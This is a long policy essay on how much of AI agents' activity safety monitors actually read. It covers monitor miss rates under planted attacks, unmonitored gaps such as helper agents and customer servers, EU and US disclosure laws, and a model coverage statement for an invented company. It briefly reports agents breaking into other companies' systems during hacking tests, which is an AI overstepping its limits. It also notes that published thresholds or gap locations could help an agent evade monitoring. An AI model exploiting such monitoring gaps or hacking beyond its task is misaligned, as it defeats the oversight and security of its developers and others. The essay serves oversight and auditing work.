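All of these figures depend on which failures the developer plants. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, tested a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used and measured miss rates from 0.2% to 23.0%, depending on the set of planted cases. With 180 failures in monitored settings, a monitor would miss perhaps one at the lowest rate and about 41 at the highest.

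A larger test would not show which rate applies to real misconduct because, as GovAI notes, such figures are informative only if synthetic attacks resemble real ones. A developer can argue that synthetic attacks resemble misconduct nobody has yet seen, but cannot measure the resemblance.

A developer can at least report results for each kind of failure and each level of difficulty instead of a single average. It can also reuse transcripts from real incidents, such as the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests. These are realistic, but there are few of them, and engineers may already have adjusted the monitor to catch them. Results on the hardest set the developer tried deserve the most attention, especially if the developer claims its monitoring would stop a capable and determined agent.

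### Reviewers who expect a test

Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted failures plausibly overstate real detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. For example, a reviewer who knows it is test week will read more carefully than usual.

One answer is to test continuously at a low rate, as TSA does with its projected images. Reviewers then always know that the next transcript could be a test, so their performance on planted failures should be closer to their normal performance. The testing may also make them better reviewers, since most of what they read will be false alarms and an occasional planted failure would keep them in practice. If five planted failures reached Anthropic's readers each week, they would make up about a tenth of the reading, and the company would have 150 results after 30 weeks.

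But reviewers who have seen many drills, like the attacks that OpenAI's staff staged, may assume that an alarming transcript is another drill. They should therefore treat every case as real until the person who holds the list of planted failures tells them otherwise. That person must also make sure that no planted flaw reaches a working product.

TSA's experience with its contractor is a reason to let outsiders run some of the tests. Charnock and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators working inside AI companies check monitors' coverage and accuracy, and whether people escalate and review flags properly. Evaluators with that access could plant failures without telling the reviewers when or where.

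### Failures planted only where the monitor looks

If the developer in the example had planted only the 180 failures in monitored settings, it would have reported a miss rate of 33% instead of 40%. The simplest way to test a monitor is to feed transcripts directly into it, but this cannot show that some transcripts never reach the monitor.

A developer that already knows a setting is unmonitored does not need to plant failures there, because it can correct the miss rate by arithmetic. The correction depends on the size of the gap, which METR and Redwood estimated at 6% to 25% for part of OpenAI's agent traffic. With the same monitor and reviewers as in the example, the end-to-end miss rate would be 37% if the gap were 6% and 50% if it were 25%.

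Planting failures is most useful in settings that people wrongly believe are monitored. Charnock and colleagues give two examples of gaps that testing the monitor alone would not expose. OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. At Anthropic, METR's first assessment found that monitoring missed all activity by helper agents started by other agents. Even a good monitor would not have flagged failures planted in that activity, and the missing flags would have given somebody a reason to investigate.

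For this to work, whoever plants the failures has to choose the places from a record that does not depend on the monitor, such as server logs. The developer should also publish how many tests it planned and completed in each setting, because a setting where no tests ran will have no recorded misses. This was the case at the airports where staff had switched off the projected images.

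## What laws require auditors and developers to disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves which monitoring figures to publish. A law could instead require every report to state what was not examined and how the reviewers chose what to examine. The European Union already requires these disclosures from auditors of large online platforms, but its rules for AI developers don't require them for monitoring, and neither do the laws in California and New York.

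### How the EU audits large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the company met its duties under the Act, such as telling users why it removed their posts. If the auditors could not examine part of what the audit covers, or could not form an opinion, Article 37(5) requires their report to explain the circumstances and the reasons.

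*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how these audits work. Auditors give a separate conclusion on each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Each conclusion requires reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. If auditors cannot reach that level, they give no conclusion and must explain why in the report. Financial auditors would mark such a case with a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, but the DSA has no label for it, so readers have to look for the explanation.

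When auditors use a sample, the platform may not interfere with its size or how they draw it. The sample must represent the whole audited period. Auditors must also consider, where appropriate, changes to the service, features such as personalisation, and groups such as minors. In their report, they must justify the sample's size and the method of choosing it.

The regulation sets no minimum sample size and does not require random selection or a margin of error. An auditor could therefore defend a sample of 50 items picked by judgment, which would not support a 3/n limit. But readers would know the sample size and why the auditor thought it was enough, which is more than readers of a company's financial audit learn.

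Auditors must also describe the tests they planned before they began, the size of error they would tolerate, and any later changes. This makes it harder to keep drawing samples until one looks good, or to quietly drop a test that went badly.

Some of the other rules deal with problems that came up in the AI reviews of 2026. Each audit period starts when the previous one ended, leaving no gap. By contrast, OpenAI chose which 18 days METR investigated after the attack on Hugging Face. The contract between the platform and its auditor must be attached to the report, and the platform may not interfere with what the auditor writes.

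### What readers learn from a gap

Suppose a platform removed 60 million posts during the audited year but has deleted its first-quarter records, which covered 15 million of those removals. The auditors randomly sample 400 of the other 45 million removals and find two in which the user never received a proper explanation.

The sample does not represent the first quarter. Unless the auditors find other evidence for those months, they probably cannot reach a conclusion on this duty for the full year. Their report would then have to explain that the records were gone and justify the sample of 400. The regulation's template also lists test results among the annexes, so readers may see the two failures.

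Readers could calculate the possible failure rate themselves. If the auditors recognised every failure in the sample, the 95% upper limit on that rate for the last three quarters is about 1.6%, or 700,000 removals. There is no such limit for the first quarter. In the worst case, 15.7 million users, or 26% of the total, got no proper explanation. A platform summarising the same evidence itself could have announced that 99.5% of the removals it checked met the rules.

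The overall opinion can still hide the gap. It is positive only if every duty received a positive conclusion, and negative if any duty received a negative one. It is positive with comments if at least one duty received that conclusion and none received a negative one. The regulation does not state how a missing conclusion counts. Read literally, its rules give odd results for an audit of 30 duties:

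| Conclusions on the 30 duties | Overall opinion |
|---|---|
| 29 positive, 1 missing | None of the three fits |
| 28 positive, 1 positive with comments, 1 missing | Positive with comments |
| 28 positive, 1 negative, 1 missing | Negative |

In the second row, a small remark about one duty allows a favourable opinion that the auditors could not give in the first row, although they know no more about the duty with missing evidence. A careful auditor would avoid this by declining to give an overall opinion, since that opinion has to cover all the duties. But someone who reads only the headline cannot tell how careful the auditor was.

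The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. Under Article 42 of the DSA, it may first remove confidential information and details that would weaken its security. Regulators get the complete report and the reasons for each removal, but the public is not entitled to the reasons. A company that breaks the DSA can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

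### What AI developers have to report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers who sign promise to send a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

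The report must describe how the developer ran and scored its tests, and the limitations of its safety measures. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. European regulators therefore receive randomly chosen records of what a model did, but from tests rather than ordinary use. Five samples are enough only to show what a test looked like, since five with no failures would rule out only failure rates above 45%.

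California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report each time they release a new model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It does not have to list what the evaluators asked to see but did not receive.

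Reports on individual models are also a poor source of facts about monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues point out that these reports cover a model at its public release, not how a company organises its own research. The agents that OpenAI and Anthropic monitor internally work mostly on that research.

SB 53 partly fills this gap. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, every three months unless they notify the office of another reasonable schedule. A coverage figure would fit naturally in this summary, but the law does not require one. The law also exempts the summaries from public records requests, so outsiders would not see the figure even if a developer included it.

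New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. A 2026 revision brought it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days.

The table compares these rules with the DSA:

| | DSA audits | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Independent auditor | Developer that signed | Developer | Developer |
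| To whom | Platform, regulators, public | AI Office; a public summary where needed | Public and Office of Emergency Services | Public and state authorities |
| Method and limits | Methods, reasons for the sample, reasons for any missing conclusion | How tests ran, limits of safety measures, five random samples per test | Summary of risk assessments and role of outside evaluators | How the developer assesses and reduces severe risks |
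| Share of AI activity monitored | Outside the law's subject | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| What the public version may leave out | Confidential and security-sensitive details | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details; the developer must describe and justify the redactions | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details |
| Maximum penalty | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

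An AI developer with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in Europe and up to $1 million (0.01% of turnover) per violation in California. Large fines alone would not lead developers to disclose coverage figures, because no rule requires them to.

California's rule on redactions is stricter than the DSA's in one respect, because the public learns what kind of information is missing and why. But the rule applies only to facts that the developer wrote down and then removed. If a monitor never read the traffic from a set of training runs, the developer has nothing from those runs to redact, and the published document looks complete.

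Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An outside auditor could compare the monitor's records with the servers' logs each year and measure coverage directly. Readers would benefit only if the auditor also had to report the result and explain any activity it could not examine, as Article 37 of the DSA requires.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement before passing the bill, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly.

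### Duties that stop short of coverage

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. This could apply to some claims about monitoring coverage. If a developer claimed to monitor 99.9% of all its agents' activity when the figure described only coding agents, California's attorney general might have a case. (OpenAI did not do this; its announcement specified coding traffic.) The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

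Because the ban doesn't penalize leaving out a coverage figure, a developer runs much less risk by publishing none than by publishing a careless one. A cautious company lawyer may conclude that it is safer not to publish a figure.

The DSA regulation handles this better because it makes auditors check that the information a platform is legally required to publish contains no material error or omission that could make it misleading. A similar check would work well for coverage figures, but only after a law required them.

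General duties to test and oversee AI systems leave similar gaps. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) analysed 37 British and European policy documents on how public bodies should check AI-produced information. Both the British and the European documents called for testing and human oversight, but they did not consistently require organisations to report that they had tested only selected items, or how they chose which outputs a person would review.

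An experiment in the same paper shows how much can depend on those two choices. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups, and compared the labels with those of human coders. The main set-up matched the human label 69.6% of the time. Its score rose to 79.0% when Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, without changing any labels.

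The filter had removed about 290 questions. Based on the published figures, the model's labels matched the human labels on only about 40% of those. If an organisation reported 79% without mentioning the filter, the figure would be true only for the easier three-quarters of its material.

The amount of human review would have varied even more. Under Yorke's rule, any output scoring below 0.99 would go to a person. The same rule would have sent 0.9% of outputs to review in one set-up and 41% in another, or roughly 11 and 490 of 1,200 questions. The scores were not calibrated probabilities, and nobody carried out the reviews. An organisation using either set-up could truthfully report that a person checks every uncertain case.

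Pistillo and colleagues similarly find that existing and proposed frameworks for AI companies mostly do not require specific information about how much research, review and decision-making the companies have handed to AI agents. They suggest that policymakers could clarify that the transparency duties in existing laws cover this information. In California, that might mean specifying what the regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services must contain, which would be a much smaller step than passing a new law.

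### California's laws on auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further bills in September 2026 about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety and risk. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version called them "effectively super-auditors" because they could judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum.

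According to the California Legislature's digest, the bill gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to take the required steps to select and regulate these organisations. The agency must also convene working groups on standards. Each organisation must identify the metrics and methods behind its assessments and file an annual report.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to an analysis for the California Senate, the 2025 version would require a state agency to set up a website where auditors enrol and people can report misconduct by enrolled auditors.

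These laws could give AI auditing some of what financial auditing already has, such as a public list of practitioners and a way to file complaints about them. They may eventually lead to common sampling rules if the working groups take up the subject. A registry shows who carried out an audit, but readers would still need the audit report to learn how much of the system's activity the auditor saw.

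The two laws also do not appear to require developers to be audited. The governor's experts recommended in November that California start requiring independent testing.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The text commits each company to four layers of checks, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

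- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and how they behave, in training and in use;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also sets no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards and could agree on a way to report coverage, but nothing commits them to do so, and the accord carries no penalty.

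The outside auditor has to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". A company could meet that standard despite large gaps in coverage. Anthropic had chosen to sample only 0.2% of the traffic in which its cyber incidents occurred, so a monitor that read 0.2% was operating as intended. An auditor might object that the accord also calls for controls that ensure models do not hack into other systems, and that reading one item in 500 cannot ensure this. Whether the auditor can pursue that objection depends on who defines what the company intended.

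The companies say in the accord that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. A legislature that copied the wording could improve it by adding a question about activity the controls do not cover.

### What California may do next

California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations on November 18 in a report that the Government Operations Agency prepared with outside experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reproduces the announcement. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing through training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design new AI.

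Several proposals would strengthen outside reviews. Licensed verification organisations would have to receive sufficient access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. In the 2026 reviews, OpenAI could redact what METR and Redwood published. Under this proposal, a developer could perhaps still keep details from the public, but not from the state.

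CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts also want California to consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting them hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories because they want to be invited back. Having the state assign auditors would remove much of that pressure.

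Neither the governor's announcement nor the CalMatters list includes a recommendation that developers disclose what share of their agents' activity a monitor reads. The experts want developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Pistillo and colleagues add that the agency recommended mandatory reporting of how autonomously AI agents carry out research. Those figures would indicate how much work the agents do, but a regulator would need another figure to know how much of that work was monitored.

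The same limitation affects the proposal to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. SB 53 counts the deadline from when the developer discovers the incident. If an agent breaks into another company's systems and its developer notices 90 days later, the state would learn of the break-in within 92 days of it happening under the proposal, compared with 105 under the present law. Better monitoring could reduce the delay far more than the shorter deadline would, but regulators cannot tell where monitoring needs to improve unless they know what it misses.

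Officials would face a similar problem with the shutdown power, which they could use only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans lose control. Much of that evidence would have to come from the developer's own monitoring, so gaps in the monitoring could leave officials without grounds to act.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

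## A coverage statement written out, and the objections to publishing one

No law yet makes AI developers reveal how much of their agents' activity a monitor reads, but a developer could publish the figure anyway. The statement below is for Larkfield, an invented company whose agents produce the 1,000,000 transcripts a week of the earlier example. It begins with the claim that most readers will remember:

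> In the week of November 2–8, 2026, we found four transcripts in which an agent broke its rules. We could not read 100,000 transcripts. We are 95% confident that no more than 1 in 300 of the rest contained a problem of the kinds we tested for.

| Field | Larkfield's entry | Mistaken reading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Population and dates | All sessions of Larkfield's agents, November 2–8. Server records show 1,000,000. Training runs are outside this report. | The figures cover training, or other weeks |
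| Exclusions and their size | 100,000 transcripts on customers' own servers: 10% of sessions, 18% of generated text | The result covers everything the agents did |
| Coverage at each stage | The monitor read 900,000 (90%) and flagged 900. An AI filter closed 600 flags. People read the other 300, and 3,000 random transcripts (0.3%). | People reviewed 90% of the activity |
| Sampling method | Simple random sample from the 900,000; each had a 1 in 300 chance. The 300 flagged transcripts are a targeted sample. | Four problems in 300 flagged transcripts is the general rate |
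| Monitor version and threshold | Version 4.2, snapshot of October 30. It flags scores of 0.80 or more (0.1% of transcripts). At 0.70 it would flag 2.1%. | Few flags mean few problems |
| Detection rate | Readers caught 120 of 200 planted failures: 90 of 100 unauthorised deletions, 30 of 100 hidden data transfers. Nobody has measured the monitor's rate. | Readers notice every problem they see |
| Results and upper limit | No problems in the random sample, four among the flags. At 95% confidence, at most 3,000 bad transcripts in the 900,000. No limit for the other 100,000. | "None found" means there were none |
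| Limits imposed by others | Customers' contracts bar Larkfield from reading the 100,000. | Larkfield chose not to look |
| Changes since the last report | Version 4.2 replaced 4.1 on November 1. Flags fell from 1,400 to 900. Unreadable transcripts rose from 80,000 to 100,000. | Fewer flags mean the agents behaved better |
| What an auditor may inspect | Server and billing records, the 900,000 transcripts, monitor settings, the list of planted failures, customer contracts | An outsider has already checked these figures |

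The upper limit is 3,000 bad transcripts, twice the limit in the earlier example, although the sample size and the average detection rate are the same. If all the bad transcripts involve hidden data transfers, readers catch only 30% of those they see, and 3/(0.3 × 3,000) is 0.33%. Larkfield doesn't know the real mix of misconduct, so it has to use the lower rate. Even that rate is an estimate from 100 planted failures, and at the bottom of its 95% interval, about 21%, the limit would be about 4,200. The sample sets no limit on misconduct that readers cannot recognise.

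Larkfield could also find out why flags fell by running versions 4.1 and 4.2 of the monitor over the same random batch of transcripts. Any difference in flags would come from the monitor, not the agents.

### The threshold

A company can truthfully announce that it sends every suspicious transcript for human review, but this means little if readers don't know how many transcripts count as suspicious. In Yorke's experiment with questions to British prime ministers, the same rule would have flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the setup.

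Yorke drew the 1,200 questions as a stratified sample from 9,061 asked between 1997 and 2008, with 60 on most topics. The eight set-ups differed in such things as whether the prompt contained worked examples, named the historical period or told the model to reason before answering. Accuracy against the human coders' labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. A program extracted a confidence score from each output, and under the rule, any output scoring below 0.99 went to review.

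In the main set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs. The labels it did not flag matched the human coders' 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all labels. A reviewer who checked only the flagged outputs would therefore have seen about two-thirds of the mismatches. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged only about 11 outputs, which could have included at most 3% of the mismatches.

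The extracted score is the highest probability that the model gave to any valid topic code at one chosen position in its output. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that position may come before the final answer, and the score may have little to do with the answer. The experiment therefore does not show that reasoning makes models more confident. It still supports publishing the share flagged, because a monitor's score could have a similar fault, and an implausibly low share would be a sign of it.

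Yorke also reran the main set-up five times with the same settings, and 5.42% of the questions changed label at least once. These runs used the provider's general name for the model, not a dated snapshot, so Yorke could not separate the effects of the set-up from changes in the model since the first experiment. Larkfield avoids this problem by naming a snapshot. It should also keep the monitor's raw scores. Yorke's original experiment had 17 set-ups, but the raw outputs were lost when a cloud environment was deleted, and usable labels and scores survived for only eight.

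### How an auditor would check the statement

The auditor should begin with the total of 1,000,000, because every percentage depends on it. Larkfield's transcript store doesn't contain sessions that never reached it, so the auditor needs records that the company keeps for other reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving auditors information about how computing power is allocated. Billing records and logs from the servers that run the models would give more detail.

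Matching individual sessions is better than matching totals, because if the store lacks 15,000 sessions but contains 15,000 duplicates, the totals agree and the gap stays hidden. An auditor who compares amounts of text should count only what the model generated, because each request usually repeats the conversation so far. Computing power is a cruder check. It could expose a whole cluster that nobody logged, but a 1% discrepancy might be ordinary waste or 10,000 missing sessions. Larkfield also keeps most of these records itself, and an invoice from an outside cloud provider is harder to falsify.

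The auditor then checks that the 3,000 transcripts were a random sample. A sampling program starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed and list always produce the same sample, so the auditor can repeat the draw. This proves little if Larkfield picked the seed, because it could have tried several. If the frame contained 1,500 bad transcripts and readers caught 60% of those they saw, each sample would have about a 5% chance of appearing clean, and 14 attempts would give a better than even chance that at least one did. If Larkfield already knew which transcripts were bad, it could search for a seed that avoided them without reading anything.

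To prevent this, the auditor can commit to a seed before the week begins:

1. The auditor picks a long random seed and sends Larkfield its cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the seed.
2. After the week ends, Larkfield fixes its list of 900,000 transcripts and sends the auditor a hash of the list and the files.
3. The auditor reveals the seed. Larkfield checks it against the fingerprint, and both sides run the same program to get the same 3,000 transcripts.

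If Larkfield knew the seed before it fixed the list, it could arrange the list so that awkward transcripts fell outside the sample. The seed must also be long, because a computer could quickly test every six-digit number against the fingerprint. The procedure cannot help with transcripts missing from the list, so the auditor reconciles the records first.

Next, the auditor relabels some transcripts without seeing Larkfield's verdicts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), similarly recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. If the auditor reread 300 of the randomly sampled transcripts and found one problem, that would suggest about 3,000 in the frame, as many as the published upper limit. Finding none in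 the 300 would still be compatible with 9,000 in the frame, even if the auditor never missed one. The auditor would learn more by mixing in planted failures, confirmed problems and some of the 600 flags that the AI filter closed, which nobody at Larkfield has read.

Finally, the auditor tests the exclusions, for example by drawing 300 of the 100,000 unreadable sessions and looking up the contract for each. If every contract forbids access, the auditor can be 95% confident that Larkfield wrongly excluded no more than 1% of the 100,000.

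Customers could reduce the gap itself. Suppose the customers holding 60,000 of the transcripts had their own staff read a random 3,000, using Larkfield's method and with the same detection rates, and found no problems. The upper limit for those 60,000 would then be about 200 bad transcripts. The worst case for the whole week would fall from 103,000 bad transcripts to about 43,000, nearly all of them in the 40,000 that remain closed.

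### What existing standards require

Outside evaluators have no uniform set of rules, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The closest to a common standard is AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

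SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by listing in its reports the model configurations it could use and the period of access. The reports also state where access was insufficient and whether redactions materially affect the conclusions. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies, adds that evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a reporting template that also covers when results become obsolete.

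Most of Larkfield's fields have some counterpart in these documents:

| Larkfield's field | Nearest existing requirement or recommendation |
|---|---|
| Population and exclusions | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: the scope of what is measured and any excluded aspects |
| Monitor version | SecureBio: the configurations and settings used in a test |
| Detection rate | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: validation of automated scores against people |
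| Limits imposed by others | AI Evaluator Forum: nature of access and terms; SecureBio: effect of redactions |
| Changes since the last report | Brundage and colleagues: conditions under which a finding stays valid; *Audit Cards*: when it becomes obsolete |
| What an auditor may inspect | Brundage and colleagues: model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews |

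Rules for reporting selection probabilities and coverage at each stage are harder to adapt from evaluation standards. Evaluators usually generate the transcripts they study, so they know how many there are. People who monitor agents study activity that others produced, and they have to determine how much there is before they can report what share they reviewed.

Yorke proposes a "short assurance record" that comes closer. It would include the tested model version, the population and exclusions, the rule for human review, and a list of untested properties. Yorke has not tested whether the record helps anyone scrutinise an AI system.

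Some evaluators already publish parts of such a statement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents inside four companies, gives the assessment dates at the top, then states that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's later summary on Claude Opus 5.5 states that METR did not assess the model's alignment. The summary also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text, although METR approved the final version.

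A checklist can still produce answers that are true but misleading. One AEF-1 question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company they assess or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses recent employees and people with job offers. He points out that one evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and METR could still answer no. His source is METR's own disclosures, but someone who read only the checklist would have missed the talks. A coverage field could fail in the same way if a company wrote "99% monitored" and meant 99% of the traffic it had chosen to monitor. Larkfield's statement therefore gives the population next to each percentage.

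### Would publication help attackers or the agents?

A list of gaps could help someone misuse an agent, and agents might come across it in training data or online. This is a strong argument against naming an unlogged cluster, but it hardly applies to random sampling. An agent that knows each readable transcript has a 1 in 300 chance of being selected still cannot tell whether people will read its own.

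The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should be explicit about an evaluation's purpose and the contexts to which its results apply. It combines this with what the UK AI Security Institute, in its summary, calls "selective disclosure", which means withholding details such as hazardous datasets and insights into defeating safeguards. The same division between what to disclose and what to withhold would work for monitoring reports.

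Two of Larkfield's entries need more care. Publishing the exact threshold might help somebody stay just below it, so Larkfield could give the number to its auditor and publish only the share flagged. The entry on exclusions is harder to make safe, because an agent may be able to tell that it is running on a customer's server, and the statement reveals that Larkfield reads nothing there. Larkfield could publish the size of the gap without the location, but readers would find it harder to judge what the missing sessions might contain. It could also withhold the location until it had arranged some monitoring there. A delay is reasonable if it has a fixed end, since otherwise a company could keep an embarrassing gap secret by never closing it.

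### Private data

Larkfield's customers may have good reasons to keep their transcripts private. Even the AI Evaluator Forum, which wants evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, makes an exception for sensitive customer data. But Larkfield can still count the transcripts it can't read.

Counts can occasionally reveal something too. If one hospital produced all 100,000 transcripts, a detailed entry might show how heavily it relied on AI agents. Larkfield could merge small categories in the public version and give the auditor the full breakdown.

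### The cost of logging and review

Logging and reviewing agents' work can be expensive. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses agents to check new clients. Recording every reasoning step and tool call would be impractical, and the records would be spread across several companies. Checking outputs in real time with AI can add more than 20% to the cost of running a model. People then have to review the alerts. In cybersecurity, analysts face thousands of alerts a day, and 71% of those in security operations centres report burnout.

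Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-risk uses more heavily and recording less about the rest. They point out that network engineers learned to log perhaps one data packet in 1,000. They add that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and an expensive one only on traffic that looked risky.

These savings make a coverage statement more necessary. When a company monitors some uses more heavily than others, readers can learn little about any one use from a single overall percentage. They also need to know how often the light check wrongly clears a transcript, because that transcript never reaches the expensive check.

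Writing the statement takes little work compared with the review it describes. If each transcript takes ten minutes, reading 3,000 a week takes 500 hours, or about 13 full-time staff. Having an auditor relabel 300 would add 50 hours. A company that can read only 300 could still publish a statement, with an upper limit of 30,000 bad transcripts in the frame instead of 3,000. That figure would look bad but would be an accurate account of the review. The main burden is measuring detection rates, because somebody has to invent convincing failures and keep them out of working products.

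### When a monitor reads everything

A company whose monitor reads every transcript might argue that it has no sample to disclose. This is partly right. Suppose Larkfield had measured its whole review chain, from monitor to human reader, and knew that each bad transcript, whatever its kind, had a 60% chance of being caught, independently of the others. Finding four would then imply, at 95% confidence, that there were at most 12 among the 900,000, compared with an upper limit of 3,000 from the random sample.

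But the limit of 12 depends entirely on that 60%, and it fails for any kind of misconduct the chain always misses. A company can measure its chain with planted failures, but people reading a random sample may still recognise something the monitor was never designed to catch. In the electronic discovery cases, a classifier had processed every document, and lawyers still sampled the ones it had set aside.

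With full automated coverage, Larkfield could therefore simplify its entry on exclusions, but it would still have to report detection rates, thresholds and the share of transcripts that people read. Readers would also need to know what "every transcript" includes. OpenAI's monitor covered nearly all internal coding traffic in March, but that figure did not include the company's other agents.

### Caveats that nobody reads

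Many people will read only the first sentence of a monitoring report, and journalists may repeat one percentage without saying what population it covers. Auditors had a related problem in 1939, when they stopped disclosing some procedures they had omitted because readers took any mention of them as a criticism of the accounts.

A one-page limit helps, but where the exception goes matters more. Larkfield puts the 100,000 unread transcripts in its opening claim, so anyone who quotes that claim in full also mentions the gap. If every company used the same fields in the same order, regular readers would soon learn where to look for changes. Some people would still quote "1 in 300" alone, but that is less misleading than "no evidence of sabotage" because it indicates that problems may remain.

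### Telling an auditor more than the public

A company could give an independent auditor everything and publish only a summary. Brundage and colleagues recommend such an arrangement, with company boards, executives and sometimes regulators receiving the full audit report and outsiders seeing a summarised or redacted version. They argue that many details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret. The AI companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), also accepts that outside assessments can help confirm a developer's safety claims.

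The public loses the chance to disagree with the auditor about the evidence, as it did with METR's heavily redacted November study of Anthropic. Outsiders also catch errors and inconsistencies that no single auditor would notice. For example, they could compare the two coverage figures for OpenAI's agents only because both were public.

Readers also have to trust that the auditor is independent. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, Tom's Guide reports. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. This appears to conflict with the forum's request, in its letter, that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 cannot remove the pressure on evaluators who hope to be invited back.

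An evaluator can set rules that stop developers from removing bad results. SecureBio states that developers have no authority to redact its unfavourable findings, although they can identify confidential business information for removal. A company could still deceive an auditor who is free to publish bad results. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They do not think audits at the top two levels are feasible yet.

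To limit what the public loses, Larkfield can publish every field, leaving out only the exact threshold and any dangerous location, and give the transcripts and technical settings to its auditor alone. The auditor should state publicly whether the published numbers match the full records and whether anything withheld would change the conclusion. Readers would still depend on the auditor's judgement about which transcripts contained a problem, but they could recalculate the upper limit themselves and compare it with the next week's.
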